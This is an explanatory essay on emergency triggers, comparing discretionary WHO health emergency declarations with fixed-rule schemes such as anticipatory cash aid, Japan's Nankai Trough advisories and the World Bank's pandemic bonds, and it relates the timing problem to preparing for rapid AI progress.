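# Emergency Triggers and How Quickly Decision-Makers Convene

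## What an emergency trigger does

An emergency trigger is a condition that sets off a stated step, such as a meeting, a payment or a grant of power, once someone with authority finds that the condition is met. Governments and international bodies write these conditions into treaties, statutes and technical manuals so that officials can bypass routine procedure when it is too slow. When a flood overwhelms a US state, the governor can ask the president for a disaster declaration, and federal money follows if the president agrees. Any member of NATO, the Western military alliance, can call the others to consult when it sees a threat. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, can determine that an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", or global health emergency for short.

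A declaration is an official or body's formal public statement that an emergency exists. The US president and the head of WHO both make declarations, while NATO members can start a consultation without one. Most declarations are yes or no, but some systems use a graded scale of alert or severity levels. The main international system for classifying hunger has five levels. In 2025, WHO moved part of the way towards a scale when amended rules added a "pandemic emergency" above the global health emergency, which had been its highest alarm.

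Officials can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning or declaration after which the feared event does not happen. A missed warning is a harmful event for which nobody issued a warning or declaration in time. Much of the criticism concerns late declarations, and the length of the delay depends on which two dates the critic compares.

### From onset to response

An emergency that goes through the full formal process has six steps: onset, detection, notification, declaration, convening and response. A lag is the time between one step and the next. The detection lag runs from onset to detection, and the notification lag from detection until a responsible authority hears of the event. The declaration lag runs from notification to declaration, the convening lag from declaration until the people with authority to decide have come together, and the response lag from their meeting until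 the first measures are complete.

Public health has exact definitions for several of these steps. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Milestone Dates Reference Guide* (2024) defines them for the 7-1-7 target of seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify, and seven days to complete the first response actions. For a disease that is not normally present, onset is the day the first linked patient fell ill. For a disease that is always present, like malaria in many countries, onset depends on a threshold, the measured value at which a trigger goes off. In the guide's example, a district passes 50 malaria cases per 100,000 people during one week. Its staff count cases weekly, so onset is the last day of that week.

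Detection is the first record of the event by anyone, in any system. A suspicion noted in a clinic's log book is enough; laboratory confirmation comes later and counts as part of the response. An outbreak can be visible for some time before anyone detects it in this sense. In an example from the 7-1-7 Alliance, a measles outbreak runs for three weeks while nobody adds up the cases. A local newspaper then reports a cluster of child deaths, and the date of detection is the day an analyst who scans the media writes it down.

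Notification is the first report to a public health authority responsible for acting. If a clinic suspects Ebola and sends a specimen to a laboratory without telling anyone else, it has detected the case, but the notification lag continues until the laboratory's result reaches the health authority. The state notifies WHO separately, usually later. The International Health Regulations, the treaty under which WHO declares global health emergencies, give a state 24 hours to notify WHO after assessing an event as a possible global health emergency. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) contains the amended text of the regulations.

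The 7-1-7 target sets no time limit for declaring an emergency, and a country could meet the whole target without declaring one. The target includes convening only at the working level, where health staff set up a coordination mechanism, for example by opening an emergency operations centre or activating incident command (a standard way of organising a response in which planners fix the roles beforehand and fill them as needed). This is one of seven early response actions. The other six are an investigation, a first risk assessment, laboratory confirmation, infection control in clinics, countermeasures in the community and communication with the public. The clock stops at the last action that applies.

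### The lags in one outbreak

In 2026 Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine, spread from eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo into Uganda. In its first bulletin, WHO (2026) dated the earliest known symptoms to 24 April, in a health worker who died in the city of Bunia. On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in the mining area of Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days. A provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola test and found nothing, because that test cannot detect Bundibugyo virus. The national laboratory confirmed the virus on 15 May, and the health ministry declared an outbreak the same day.

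WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a global health emergency on 16 May, according to WHO's bulletins, though the formal statement, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (WHO, 2026), is dated 17 May. His expert advisers, the Emergency Committee, met on 19 May, and recommendations to governments followed on 22 May, according to the second bulletin from WHO (2026). The alert came 11 days after the first known symptoms, confirmation 10 days after the alert, the international declaration one or two days after confirmation, and the recommendations five or six days after the declaration, for a total of 28 days.

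That arithmetic is less reliable than it looks. Both bulletins describe a "four-week detection gap" between first symptoms and laboratory confirmation, but the dates WHO gives for the gap, 25 April and 14 May, are only 19 days apart. The 7-1-7 Alliance also dates detection to when somebody first records the suspicion, rather than to laboratory confirmation. That must have happened by 5 May, so the detection lag by the Alliance's definition was at most 11 days.

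Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026) reported that genetic sequencing placed the start of the outbreak in February, earlier than first estimated. WHO's Africa director, Mohamed Janabi, announced the finding in August, when more than 2,000 people had died, and said doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria and typhoid. The revision lengthened the measured time from onset to the national declaration from three weeks to about three months, although the date of the declaration had not changed. Investigators often learn the true onset only afterwards, and they usually revise it backwards as they find earlier cases, so a lag calculated in the first weeks of an emergency is better read as a minimum.

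### Meetings before declarations, and after

The order of the steps can also vary. A chart from WHO (2023) shows the usual sequence for a global health emergency: WHO receives a signal or notification, verifies it and assesses the risk, and the Director-General then considers convening an Emergency Committee, which advises on whether to declare an emergency. The response to COVID-19 followed this sequence. As Tedros recalled at a press conference in May 2023 (transcript in WHO, 2023), WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and he declared a global health emergency on 30 January 2020 on the advice of a committee he had already convened.

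In May 2026 the Director-General declared the emergency before convening the committee, which he told reporters no Director-General had done before (WHO, 2026). The regulations allow this. The Director-General must consult the affected states, and if they agree that there is an emergency, he asks the committee for its views on what to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee must also consider whether there is an emergency. Congo and Uganda did not object. The committee met two or three days after the declaration and agreed with it, so declaring first probably saved about two or three days, which is useful but little compared with the weeks lost before anyone raised the alert.

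Rapid response teams were already investigating in Mongbwalu and neighbouring Rwampara by 13 May, before anyone had confirmed a virus or made a declaration of any kind. Formal notification may have lagged behind the response. The bulletin that announced the global health emergency includes follow-up with both countries on their official notification among WHO's tasks.

Strictly speaking, a meeting of the Emergency Committee does not convene decision-makers, because the committee has no authority to decide. It advises the Director-General, who decides whether to declare an emergency. He can only advise governments, which decide nearly everything else. In his declaration, Tedros urged Congo and Uganda to set up emergency operations centres under the authority of the head of state. The meetings that can move staff and money would take place there, but the sequence above includes no dates for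 them.

### The test, the decider and the consequence

Any trigger comes apart into a test, a person or body that decides whether the test is met, and whatever follows if it is.

The test can be a threshold, like the malaria figure, which anyone with the data can check, or it can require judgement. WHO's test for a global health emergency requires an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through international spread and may need a coordinated international response. When Tedros applied it in May 2026, Congo's Ituri province had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. A threshold based on confirmed cases would have counted only the eight. His statement instead pointed to signs of uncounted cases: eight of the first 13 samples were positive, clusters of unexplained deaths were appearing across the province, and two travellers with no apparent link to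 each other had fallen ill in Kampala. WHO gave uncertainty about the outbreak's true size as one reason for calling it extraordinary. A judgement can take such evidence into account, but the result depends on who makes it.

Tests also differ in whether the harm must already have happened. The definition of a pandemic emergency has four conditions, including wide spread between countries and health systems pushed past their capacity. A high risk is enough for three of the four. Tedros decided that the outbreak did not qualify, and the committee agreed.

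Some emergency triggers convene people, some release money, and some give officials powers they otherwise lack. A few do none of these directly and only put a finding on record.

| Mechanism | Who decides | On what test | What it releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO global health emergency | WHO's Director-General, after consulting the affected states and with advice from an Emergency Committee | An extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through international spread and may need a coordinated response | Non-binding recommendations to governments; offers of further WHO help |
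| US major disaster declaration | The president, at the request of a governor or tribal leader | An effective response is beyond the means of state and local government | Federal money and assistance |
| Famine classification | Food security analysts, with review by an independent committee | In one area, at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, about 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and two people in 10,000 die each day | Nothing automatic; a public finding that donors may act on |
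| UN Charter, Article 99 | The UN Secretary-General | A matter that in his or her opinion may threaten international peace and security | A place for the matter before the Security Council |
| NATO treaty, Article 4 | Any member state | In that member's opinion, a threat to the territory, independence or security of any member | Consultation among all members |
| US systemic risk exception for banks | The Treasury secretary, in consultation with the president, on the recommendation of two-thirds of the boards of both the Federal Reserve and the federal deposit insurer | Closing a failed bank in the cheapest way would seriously harm the economy or financial stability | Power for the deposit insurer to go beyond the cheapest method, for example by protecting uninsured deposits |

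Article 99 and Article 4, the two triggers that only convene people, have the loosest tests in the table, since the opinion of one official or one government is enough. The bank exception, which allows very large sums to be committed, needs the agreement of two boards and a cabinet secretary. This makes rough sense, because an unnecessary guarantee may cost billions, while an unnecessary meeting takes a day of some busy people's time. The famine classification doesn't follow this pattern. It has the most demanding numerical thresholds of the six triggers, but nobody is obliged to act when an area meets them.

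WHO's declaration is also an awkward case, because it obliges the Director-General to issue recommendations but the regulations attach no fixed sum of money to it. The recommendations lapse after three months unless he extends them. Tedros did approve $3.4 million for the Ebola response from WHO's contingency fund, on top of roughly $500,000 he had approved earlier.

### Why the question arises for AI

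Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that compresses years of advances into months or less. They are most concerned about automated AI research, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development themselves. Better systems do more of the research, which produces better systems. They call the evidence preliminary and in places mixed. If their central estimates held and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. By comparison, in the Ebola outbreak, WHO issued formal recommendations four weeks after the first symptoms then known, under rules that had been in place for years.

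Chan and colleagues argue that policymakers must prepare in advance and activate those preparations as evidence comes in. An intelligence explosion would bring a rapid series of decisions about training and deploying ever more capable systems, while legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. A government that began work on safeguards only once the capabilities had arrived would finish too late. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also argue for starting now, because they expect consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions to arrive in quick succession. Activating the preparations requires a trigger, but the first of its three parts, a precise test for when an intelligence explosion has begun, is still missing. Chan and colleagues leave that test to future work, and much of the data for it exists only inside the companies that build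 the systems.

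## The case for fixing the trigger in advance

Most emergency triggers leave the decision to someone's judgement at the time. Some people blame this for much of the delay and argue that governments should decide in advance what will trigger a response, what the response will be and how it will be funded. *Dull Disasters?* (2016) makes this case. Its authors are Daniel Clarke, an actuary turned economist who worked at the World Bank, and Stefan Dercon, who was chief economist of Britain's aid ministry. They wrote mainly about floods, droughts, earthquakes and epidemics in poor countries, where help depends on appeals made after the disaster. Under this system, which they call begging-bowl financing, donors and governments negotiate over who pays and wait for more information while the damage grows.

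Clarke and Dercon's model is the iddir, an Ethiopian funeral society. The one they describe has 54 members who pay a fixed yearly fee, and when a member dies, the family gets a fixed sum in cash. Nobody assesses need or argues about the size of the funeral. A government can't plan its whole earthquake response this way, so Clarke and Dercon would automate only a minimal first response. Cash might go to the poorest households once satellite data show that the rains have failed, or a repair budget for key roads and hospitals might open after an earthquake of a given magnitude. Officials could add to this at their discretion.

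People undervalue the future and tend to stay with what they are already doing, which before an emergency usually means doing nothing. Pension schemes get round the same inertia by enrolling workers automatically and letting them opt out. Clarke and Dercon want disaster plans to work the same way, so that the response starts when the trigger is met unless a leader stops it and explains why. Everyone who signed the plan also shares responsibility for the payment, whereas an official who decides alone to spend money on a forecast that proves wrong takes all the blame. And responders who know how much money will come, and when, can list households and sign contracts with builders beforehand.

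### When acting early pays

Forecasters use the cost-loss rule to decide whether to act on an uncertain warning. Under the rule, acting is justified when p × B > C, where p is the probability of the event, B is the loss averted by acting now, and C is the cost of acting.

Suppose a suspected outbreak has a 30% chance of being real (p), and a first response costs $1 million (C). A real outbreak would do $6 million of harm without a response, but only $1 million if the response began today, so the benefit of responding today (B) is $5 million. Then p × B is $1.5 million, which exceeds C, so the health authority should act, as it should at any probability above C/B, or 20%. An authority that always acted at exactly 20% would raise four false alarms for every real outbreak and still break even, leaving aside any effect on how people treat the next warning.

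Officials can also wait for better information, but the faster losses grow, the more harm waiting does. If losses double every d weeks, waiting w weeks multiplies them by 2^(w/d). If they double every two weeks and nothing slows the growth, a four-week wait multiplies them by 4 and a twelve-week wait by 64.

Sometimes waiting is still right. In the example, suppose that the harm a response comes too late to prevent starts at $1 million and doubles every two weeks, and that a laboratory can settle whether the outbreak is real. If the result takes two weeks, that harm grows by $1 million, at an expected cost of 0.3 × $1 million = $300,000. Waiting also brings a 70% chance of saving the $1 million response, worth $700,000, so the authority should wait. If the result takes four weeks, the harm grows by $3 million, the expected cost is $900,000, and the authority should act at once. The two options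 break even at about three and a half weeks. Designers can build this calculation into a rule fixed in advance, but only if they have guessed the growth rate roughly right.

### Aid released on a forecast

The Red Cross and several UN agencies already run programmes of this kind, which they call anticipatory action. An agency picks a hazard and a forecast threshold, lists what it will do, and arranges the funding. When the forecast passes the threshold, the money goes out before the flood or drought peaks. In the Red Cross version, an emergency fund pays for a plan over five years, including stocks and training, and caps the number of payouts. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) counted 146 activations in 54 countries in 2025, which released almost $120 million.

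Studies of whether earlier money does more good have had mixed results. *Impact evaluation of anticipatory action in Nepal* describes a randomised trial by the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, during the 2022 monsoon. Soon after the flood, households that got cash early scored 6% higher on a standard measure of diet than households due to get it later, and 25% fewer of them had borrowed food. The gap mostly closed once the second group was paid. *The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a randomised trial in Niger, where satellite data triggered payments before the hungry months preceding the harvest. Large early transfers left people better off before and during those months than conventional aid did, but the difference did not last and livelihoods showed no discernible change. *The importance of being early?* (Pople,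 Hill and colleagues, 2026) examines cash that arrived five days before a flood's peak in Bangladesh. Recipients lost fewer assets, and their welfare was still higher three months after the flood.

In *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, Humphrey and Kurtz (2026) argue that early cash makes a lasting difference when the coming shock threatens major losses, households know how to avert them, and the payment is large enough to let them do so. In Somalia, both a lump sum of $210 and three monthly payments of $70 improved food security before a forecast drought, but only the lump sum significantly reduced livestock deaths. In northeast Nigeria, a $400 transfer before a flood did no more for food consumption than the same help afterwards, though it let people reinforce shelters and move belongings. Nobody has yet designed a trial to test directly whether the severity of the shock explains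 when early cash has lasting effects, and the Nigerian study did not follow households for long enough to show a lasting benefit.

The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, puts the net benefit of early action over traditional aid at 30% in southern Africa's 2023–2024 drought (*Anticipatory Action*, 2025), though OCHA helps run such schemes. GPPi's *Getting Ahead of Humanitarian Crises* (2026), an independent evaluation of Germany's funding, found clear evidence that early action reduced losses. It was less positive than OCHA about cost efficiency, because savings depend on large payouts and reusable plans, which the projects it examined had only in part.

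All these studies compare early help with late help or none, so they estimate B and support the claim that speed has some value. Whether a fixed rule makes the response faster is a separate question, and the Japanese earthquake system and the World Bank's pandemic bonds are better evidence on it.

### An earthquake that convenes a panel

The Nankai Trough is a trench off Japan's Pacific coast where great earthquakes recur, sometimes in pairs, as in 1944 and 1946. Japan's Cabinet Office explains in *初めての「南海トラフ地震臨時情報」を受けての防災対応に関する検証と改善* (2026) that seismologists cannot reliably predict these earthquakes but can say when one has become more likely than usual. Since 2019, Japan has applied this limited knowledge through a two-stage trigger. When a measurement crosses a set threshold, a panel of experts meets and judges whether the risk has risen. The seismologist Naoshi Hirata writes in *はじめて発表された南海トラフ地震臨時情報*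 that the Japan Meteorological Agency monitors the area around the clock and calls the panel after any earthquake of magnitude 6.8 or more, or after an unusual slow slip of the fault.

The system issued its first advisory on 8 August 2024. The times below come from the Japan Meteorological Agency's *運用開始後、初めての南海トラフ地震臨時情報* (2024) and, for the tsunami advisory, from Nagoya University's *2024年8月8日16時42分頃日向灘の地震* (2024).

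| Time | Event | Minutes after the earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| 16:42 | Earthquake off Miyazaki, in the southwest | 0 |
| 16:52 | Tsunami advisory for nearby coasts | 10 |
| 17:00 | Agency announces that it is investigating a link to the Nankai Trough | 18 |
| 17:30 | Expert panel meets | 48 |
| 19:15 | Agency issues a "megathrust earthquake" advisory, the lower of two levels | 153 |

The Japan Meteorological Agency's 17:00 bulletin, *南海トラフ地震臨時情報（調査中）* (2024), gave a first estimate of magnitude 6.9, barely over the threshold. The agency later raised the estimate to 7.1. Nobody had to decide whether a borderline earthquake justified calling a meeting, because the rule, set years before, already required one.

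The risk was small. The Japan Meteorological Agency's advisory, *南海トラフ地震臨時情報（巨大地震注意）* (2024), cited 1,437 earthquakes worldwide of magnitude 7 or more, six of which were followed within a week by a magnitude 8-class earthquake in the same area. That is about one in 240, so by the cost-loss rule a precaution is worthwhile only if the loss it would avert in such an earthquake is more than 240 times its cost. Checking an evacuation route easily meets that test, but leaving hotels empty for a week is much harder to justify.

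Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told people on 9 August to carry on with travel and family visits. Jiji Press' *南海トラフ情報、発信検証へ 政府「過剰反応招いた」* (2024) reported that hotel cancellations still rose above normal in Mie, Wakayama, Tokushima, Ehime, Kochi and Miyazaki prefectures, shoppers hoarded supplies, and some railways slowed or suspended trains. Some officials thought Kishida had undercut his message by calling off a foreign trip at the last minute. The government ended its call for special caution on 15 August, and the great earthquake had not occurred by then.

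That December, a review by Japan's Cabinet Office (*南海トラフ地震臨時情報(巨大地震注意)発表を受けての防災対応に関する検証と改善方策*, 2024) surveyed local authorities and businesses and found that too few had known about the system beforehand and that some were unsure how to respond. The Cabinet Office and the agency now plan to hold a joint press conference promptly after any advisory, with diagrams showing how the recommended precautions differ from everyday ones. The meeting had convened in 48 minutes, and most of the trouble came from the next step, which planners had specified less well.

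### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds are the strongest counterexample. After the slow response to Ebola in West Africa in 2014, the Bank set up a fund to get money quickly to the world's poorest countries in an epidemic. Its larger part, the "insurance window", offered up to $425 million from 2017. Investors put up money, donors paid them premiums, and the investors would lose some or all of their stake if an outbreak met certain conditions. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), a coronavirus outbreak had to meet all of these:

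- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- there were at least 250 cases in total;
- at least 250 people had died in the Bank's client countries;
- more than one country had at least 20 deaths;
- more than 20% of the cases were confirmed;
- cases in client countries were growing exponentially, as calculated by AIR Worldwide, an independent modelling firm.

The Center for Global Development recalled that the brochure had promised money "within days of an outbreak". The Bank dated the start of COVID-19 to 31 December 2019, so the required 12 weeks ended on 24 March 2020. Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond?* cites WHO's count two days earlier of 292,142 cases in 187 countries and territories. On 9 April, the first date the bonds could have paid, AIR reported that the outbreak had not met the conditions. On 17 April it reported that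 the outbreak had met them, and ten days later the fund's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries. The trigger took effect 11 weeks after WHO's Director-General, using his judgement, had declared a global health emergency. An epidemic that doubles every two weeks would grow 64-fold during the 12-week wait, before anyone checked the other criteria.

The World Bank replied that the money had come early for the countries concerned, since the poorest had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62% of the world total, when the bonds paid. But those cases came from 59 countries, as Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection pointed out in *The future of pandemic financing*, so a different measure would have shown a severe crisis much sooner. The count also depended on reporting by the countries least able to test, a weakness that Euromoney's *Pandemic bond trigger failure shows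 flaws of relying on reporting* identified at the time. The bonds did fine as insurance, given the $107.2 million donors had paid in premiums.

The trigger was slow partly because investors needed an unambiguous definition of when they would lose their money, and early case counts are erratic. Meenan also suspects that the growth condition was included partly to lower the premiums by making a payout less likely. In a 2017 paper cited in the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in Covid-19 response* (2020), Clare Wenham of the London School of Economics found that only two of 60 past outbreaks would have triggered the insurance. Meanwhile, the fund's smaller "cash window", where a steering body decided whether to pay, had paid out $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in Congo. The Bank did not renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020.

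### Objections and replies

A rule can also miss the event altogether. CARE International's *The Gap Between Building Anticipatory Action Frameworks and Their Activation* (2026) describes Cyclone Fytia, which hit nine regions of Madagascar around 1 February 2026. The Red Cross had finished a cyclone plan the previous October, but Fytia developed so quickly that it never met the triggers, and no money went out. In a 2024 survey of Asia and the Pacific, 62% of schemes had never released anything. That figure is hard to interpret because it includes schemes still in development and others that may not yet have faced a qualifying event. Clarke and Dercon cite firmer evidence: rainfall indexes for Indian farmers missed about one catastrophic year in three.

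Supporters of fixed triggers reply that a rule only has to work better than waiting, and that officials should keep a discretionary backup for emergencies the rule misses. Reviewing the rule after a miss also helps. After a miss in Madagascar, the Red Cross and the government's disaster agency immediately revised their plan, and the revised plan released money before Cyclone Gezani struck on 10 February.

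A second objection is that people will manipulate the numbers. A state government can inflate its losses, and a farmer with guaranteed compensation may stop protecting the crop. Clarke and Dercon borrow remedies from insurers, who have long dealt with this problem. Rainfall and ground shaking are much harder to fake than damage claims, though they match actual losses less closely. When Mexico's former disaster fund relied on damage claims, it sent independent assessors, overseen jointly by the government and its reinsurers. In practice, manipulation may matter less than disagreement over whose data count. During Ethiopia's 2024 floods, according to CARE International, forecasts repeatedly met the World Food Programme's triggers, but the national authorities refused to release the money because the forecasts conflicted with their own. Clarke and Dercon expected the political consequences to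 deter leaders from stopping an automatic response, but they did not in Ethiopia. Malawi avoids the dispute by using only triggers it can monitor with national data, which means ignoring some good foreign forecasts.

The hardest objection to fixing triggers in advance concerns kinds of events that nobody has listed. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the plans did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19. The 2026 Ebola outbreak raised the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since a trigger based on the standard test would have missed the species involved, which that test cannot detect.

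One reply is to tie the trigger to what a threat can do rather than to a prediction of when it will arrive. AI companies attempt this with if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a system reaches a stated capability. Mengesha and colleagues think this only partly solves the problem, because people can still dispute where the threshold lies or whether a system has crossed it. They also recommend that governments prepare responses that are useful across many crises. In their pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried, so a government could prepare both before agreeing on which threat was most likely. The ranking is tentative because the team rated only 13 of 65 possible responses, but it suggests making the automatic step a general one, such as a meeting, and letting the people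 who attend choose the measures. Someone must still recognise when an unlisted event warrants a meeting, and Clarke and Dercon, too, rely on officials' discretion for that.

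## The case for official judgement: the WHO's global health emergencies

WHO's International Health Regulations once applied to a fixed list of diseases. The 1969 version listed six, and amendments in 1973 and 1981 cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a release from WHO's regional office for the Americas. SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease, was not on the list when it spread across continents in 2003, so the regulations did not require states to report it. Two years later, governments rewrote the regulations, replacing the list with a general test for WHO's Director-General to apply.

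The argument for this arrangement is that rules written for past events don't work for new ones, so an official accountable for the decision should weigh each case with expert advice. Reza Khabook, a legal researcher, writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) that the threshold for a global health emergency is deliberately broad, so that WHO keeps sight of new threats and states report them early. Zika is probably the best example. The virus usually causes a mild illness, and few people listing dangerous diseases in 2014 would have included it. In February 2016 Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency over clusters of babies born in Brazil with abnormally small heads, when scientists still only suspected that Zika was the cause.

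### From a report to a declaration

The regulations still contain a short list, at the first step. Health officials in every country must report even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. For other events they use a flowchart called the decision instrument, which asks four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
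- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. Officials must always apply the questions to certain diseases, including Ebola, cholera and yellow fever. They don't need to know an event's cause, so a cluster of unexplained deaths can qualify. WHO can also learn of an event from other sources, such as news reports, and ask the government to verify it. The government then has 24 hours to send a first reply.

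From there the process depends on judgement. The Director-General must consider information from the affected state, the decision instrument, the Emergency Committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and disruption to traffic. He picks the committee from a standing roster of experts. The affected state can nominate a member and put its case to the meeting. A declaration allows WHO to publish what a state has told it in confidence, which it can otherwise do only in limited circumstances.

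A "pandemic emergency" is a level above a global health emergency. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines it by wide spread and overwhelmed health systems, together with two further conditions. The disease must cause, or be at high risk of causing, substantial social or economic disruption, and it must require rapid international action involving whole governments. The Director-General decides by the same procedure as for a global health emergency. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected the 2024 amendments, so the legal effect of a pandemic emergency on them is unclear.

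### Nine declarations

WHO has declared nine global health emergencies since the current regulations took effect in 2007.

| Emergency | First report to WHO | First committee meeting | Declaration | Days from report to meeting | Days from report to declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 "swine" influenza | 18 Apr 2009 | 25 Apr 2009 | 25 Apr 2009 | 7 | 7 |
| Polio | No single report | 28 Apr 2014 | 5 May 2014 | – | – |
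| Ebola, West Africa | 23 Mar 2014 | 6 Aug 2014 | 8 Aug 2014 | 136 | 138 |
| Birth defects linked to Zika | 30 Oct 2015 | 1 Feb 2016 | 1 Feb 2016 | 94 | 94 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 Aug 2018 | 17 Oct 2018 | 17 Jul 2019 | 77 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 Dec 2019 | 22 Jan 2020 | 30 Jan 2020 | 22 | 30 |
| Mpox, worldwide | 7 May 2022 | 23 Jun 2022 | 23 Jul 2022 | 47 | 77 |
| Mpox, central Africa | No single report | 14 Aug 2024 | 14 Aug 2024 | – | – |
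| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) | 5 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 14 | 12 |

The dates of first report are less certain than the other dates. In 2009, for example, Mexico told WHO's regional office about an unusual outbreak of respiratory illness several days before the United States reported the new virus. Polio and central African mpox had been spreading for months or years before WHO declared them emergencies.

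For the seven emergencies with a usable starting date, the median lag from report to declaration is 77 days, with a range of 7 to 350. That is a wide spread for one official applying one test, even allowing for how different the diseases were. In West Africa nearly the whole lag came before the committee first met, whereas in eastern Congo 273 of the 350 days came after the first meeting.

### A complaint of haste and a case of delay

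The 2009 declaration was the fastest of the nine, and the pandemic that followed drew the loudest complaints of overreaction. Most of the anger, though, was about a separate six-phase scale that WHO then used for influenza pandemics, which Chan moved to its top phase on 11 June. That phase was defined by where the virus was spreading, regardless of how ill it made people. Britain and several other countries had signed dormant vaccine contracts that took effect at that phase, and they ended up with far more vaccine than people wanted, for an illness that was mild in most patients.

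In 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused health authorities, including WHO, of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ* that experts who had helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from it. WHO had also kept the names of most Emergency Committee members secret. In 2011 an independent review led by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised the secrecy and the lack of a usable measure of severity.

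The pandemic also killed more people than it seemed to at the time. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2012 that between 151,700 and 575,400 people had died. The 2009 pandemic is weak evidence against official judgement anyway, because the alarm that people objected to was close to a fixed rule that triggered spending automatically.

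The Ebola epidemic of 2014 is far more damaging to the case for official judgement. Guinea reported it on 23 March. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity treating many of the patients, called the outbreak unprecedented on 31 March and out of control in June. Chan convened the committee on 6 August. Its members unanimously agreed that it was an emergency, and she declared one on 8 August, by which time more than 900 people had died.

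In March 2015, Maria Cheng and Raphael Satter of the Associated Press reported on internal WHO emails they had obtained. Staff had raised the possibility of a declaration about two months before it came, but senior officials had resisted, partly because they feared angering the governments concerned and harming their economies. A memo in June warned that even convening the committee could be seen as a "hostile act". A WHO-appointed panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, later called the delays unjustifiable.

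The epidemic went on to kill more than 11,000 people. Nobody can say how many an earlier declaration would have saved, since the affected countries also lacked beds, staff and laboratories. The experts did not cause the delay, because they supported a declaration the first time they were asked.

### When the committee says no

In three later emergencies, the experts contributed to the delay. During the 2018–2019 outbreak in eastern Congo, the committee met in October, April and June and advised against a declaration each time. In April it said that declaring an emergency would bring no added benefit, though the definition of an emergency does not mention benefit. Tedros followed the committee's advice until July 2019, when he declared an emergency after the virus had reached Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border, and about 1,700 people had died.

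When the committee first met on COVID-19, on 22 and 23 January 2020, WHO knew of fewer than 600 cases and the members were about evenly split on whether to declare an emergency. Tedros did not declare one. A week later the count was almost 7,800, partly because China was testing more people, and nearly all the members were in favour. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a review led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. By that reckoning, relying on judgement delayed the declaration by eight days. The panel was more critical of the many governments that did little through February, which it called a lost month. It also asked for clear, published criteria for future declarations, which would make official judgement work somewhat more like a rule.

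In 2022, Tedros and the committee disagreed openly over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox. In June, with about 3,000 cases outside the countries where the virus normally circulates, the committee advised against declaring an emergency. When it met again on 21 July, there were more than 14,000 cases, and members still leaned against a declaration by nine to six. Tedros declared an emergency two days later, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's backing. This fits the theory that an accountable official should be able to override divided experts. It is harder to judge whether he was right. New cases peaked within weeks, but many of the men most at risk had already changed their behaviour, and vaccination was under way.

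### The Ebola emergency of May 2026

On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over Bundibugyo virus before his committee had met, citing the need for urgent action, as WHO's record of his briefing shows. The regulations allow this when the affected states agree, but they also list the committee's advice among the things he "shall consider", so it is slightly arguable whether he can decide before receiving it. The committee agreed with him two days later, which made the question largely moot.

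The declaration was a good judgement on the evidence available that weekend. Tedros had inferred from indirect signs that the outbreak might be much larger than the few confirmed cases suggested. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that between 400 and 800 people in Congo had probably caught the virus by that day, and could not rule out more than 1,000. Akem and Oben (2026) cite that estimate in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*. They conclude from public documents that the main delay came in the 20 days between the first known symptoms and the first positive laboratory result.

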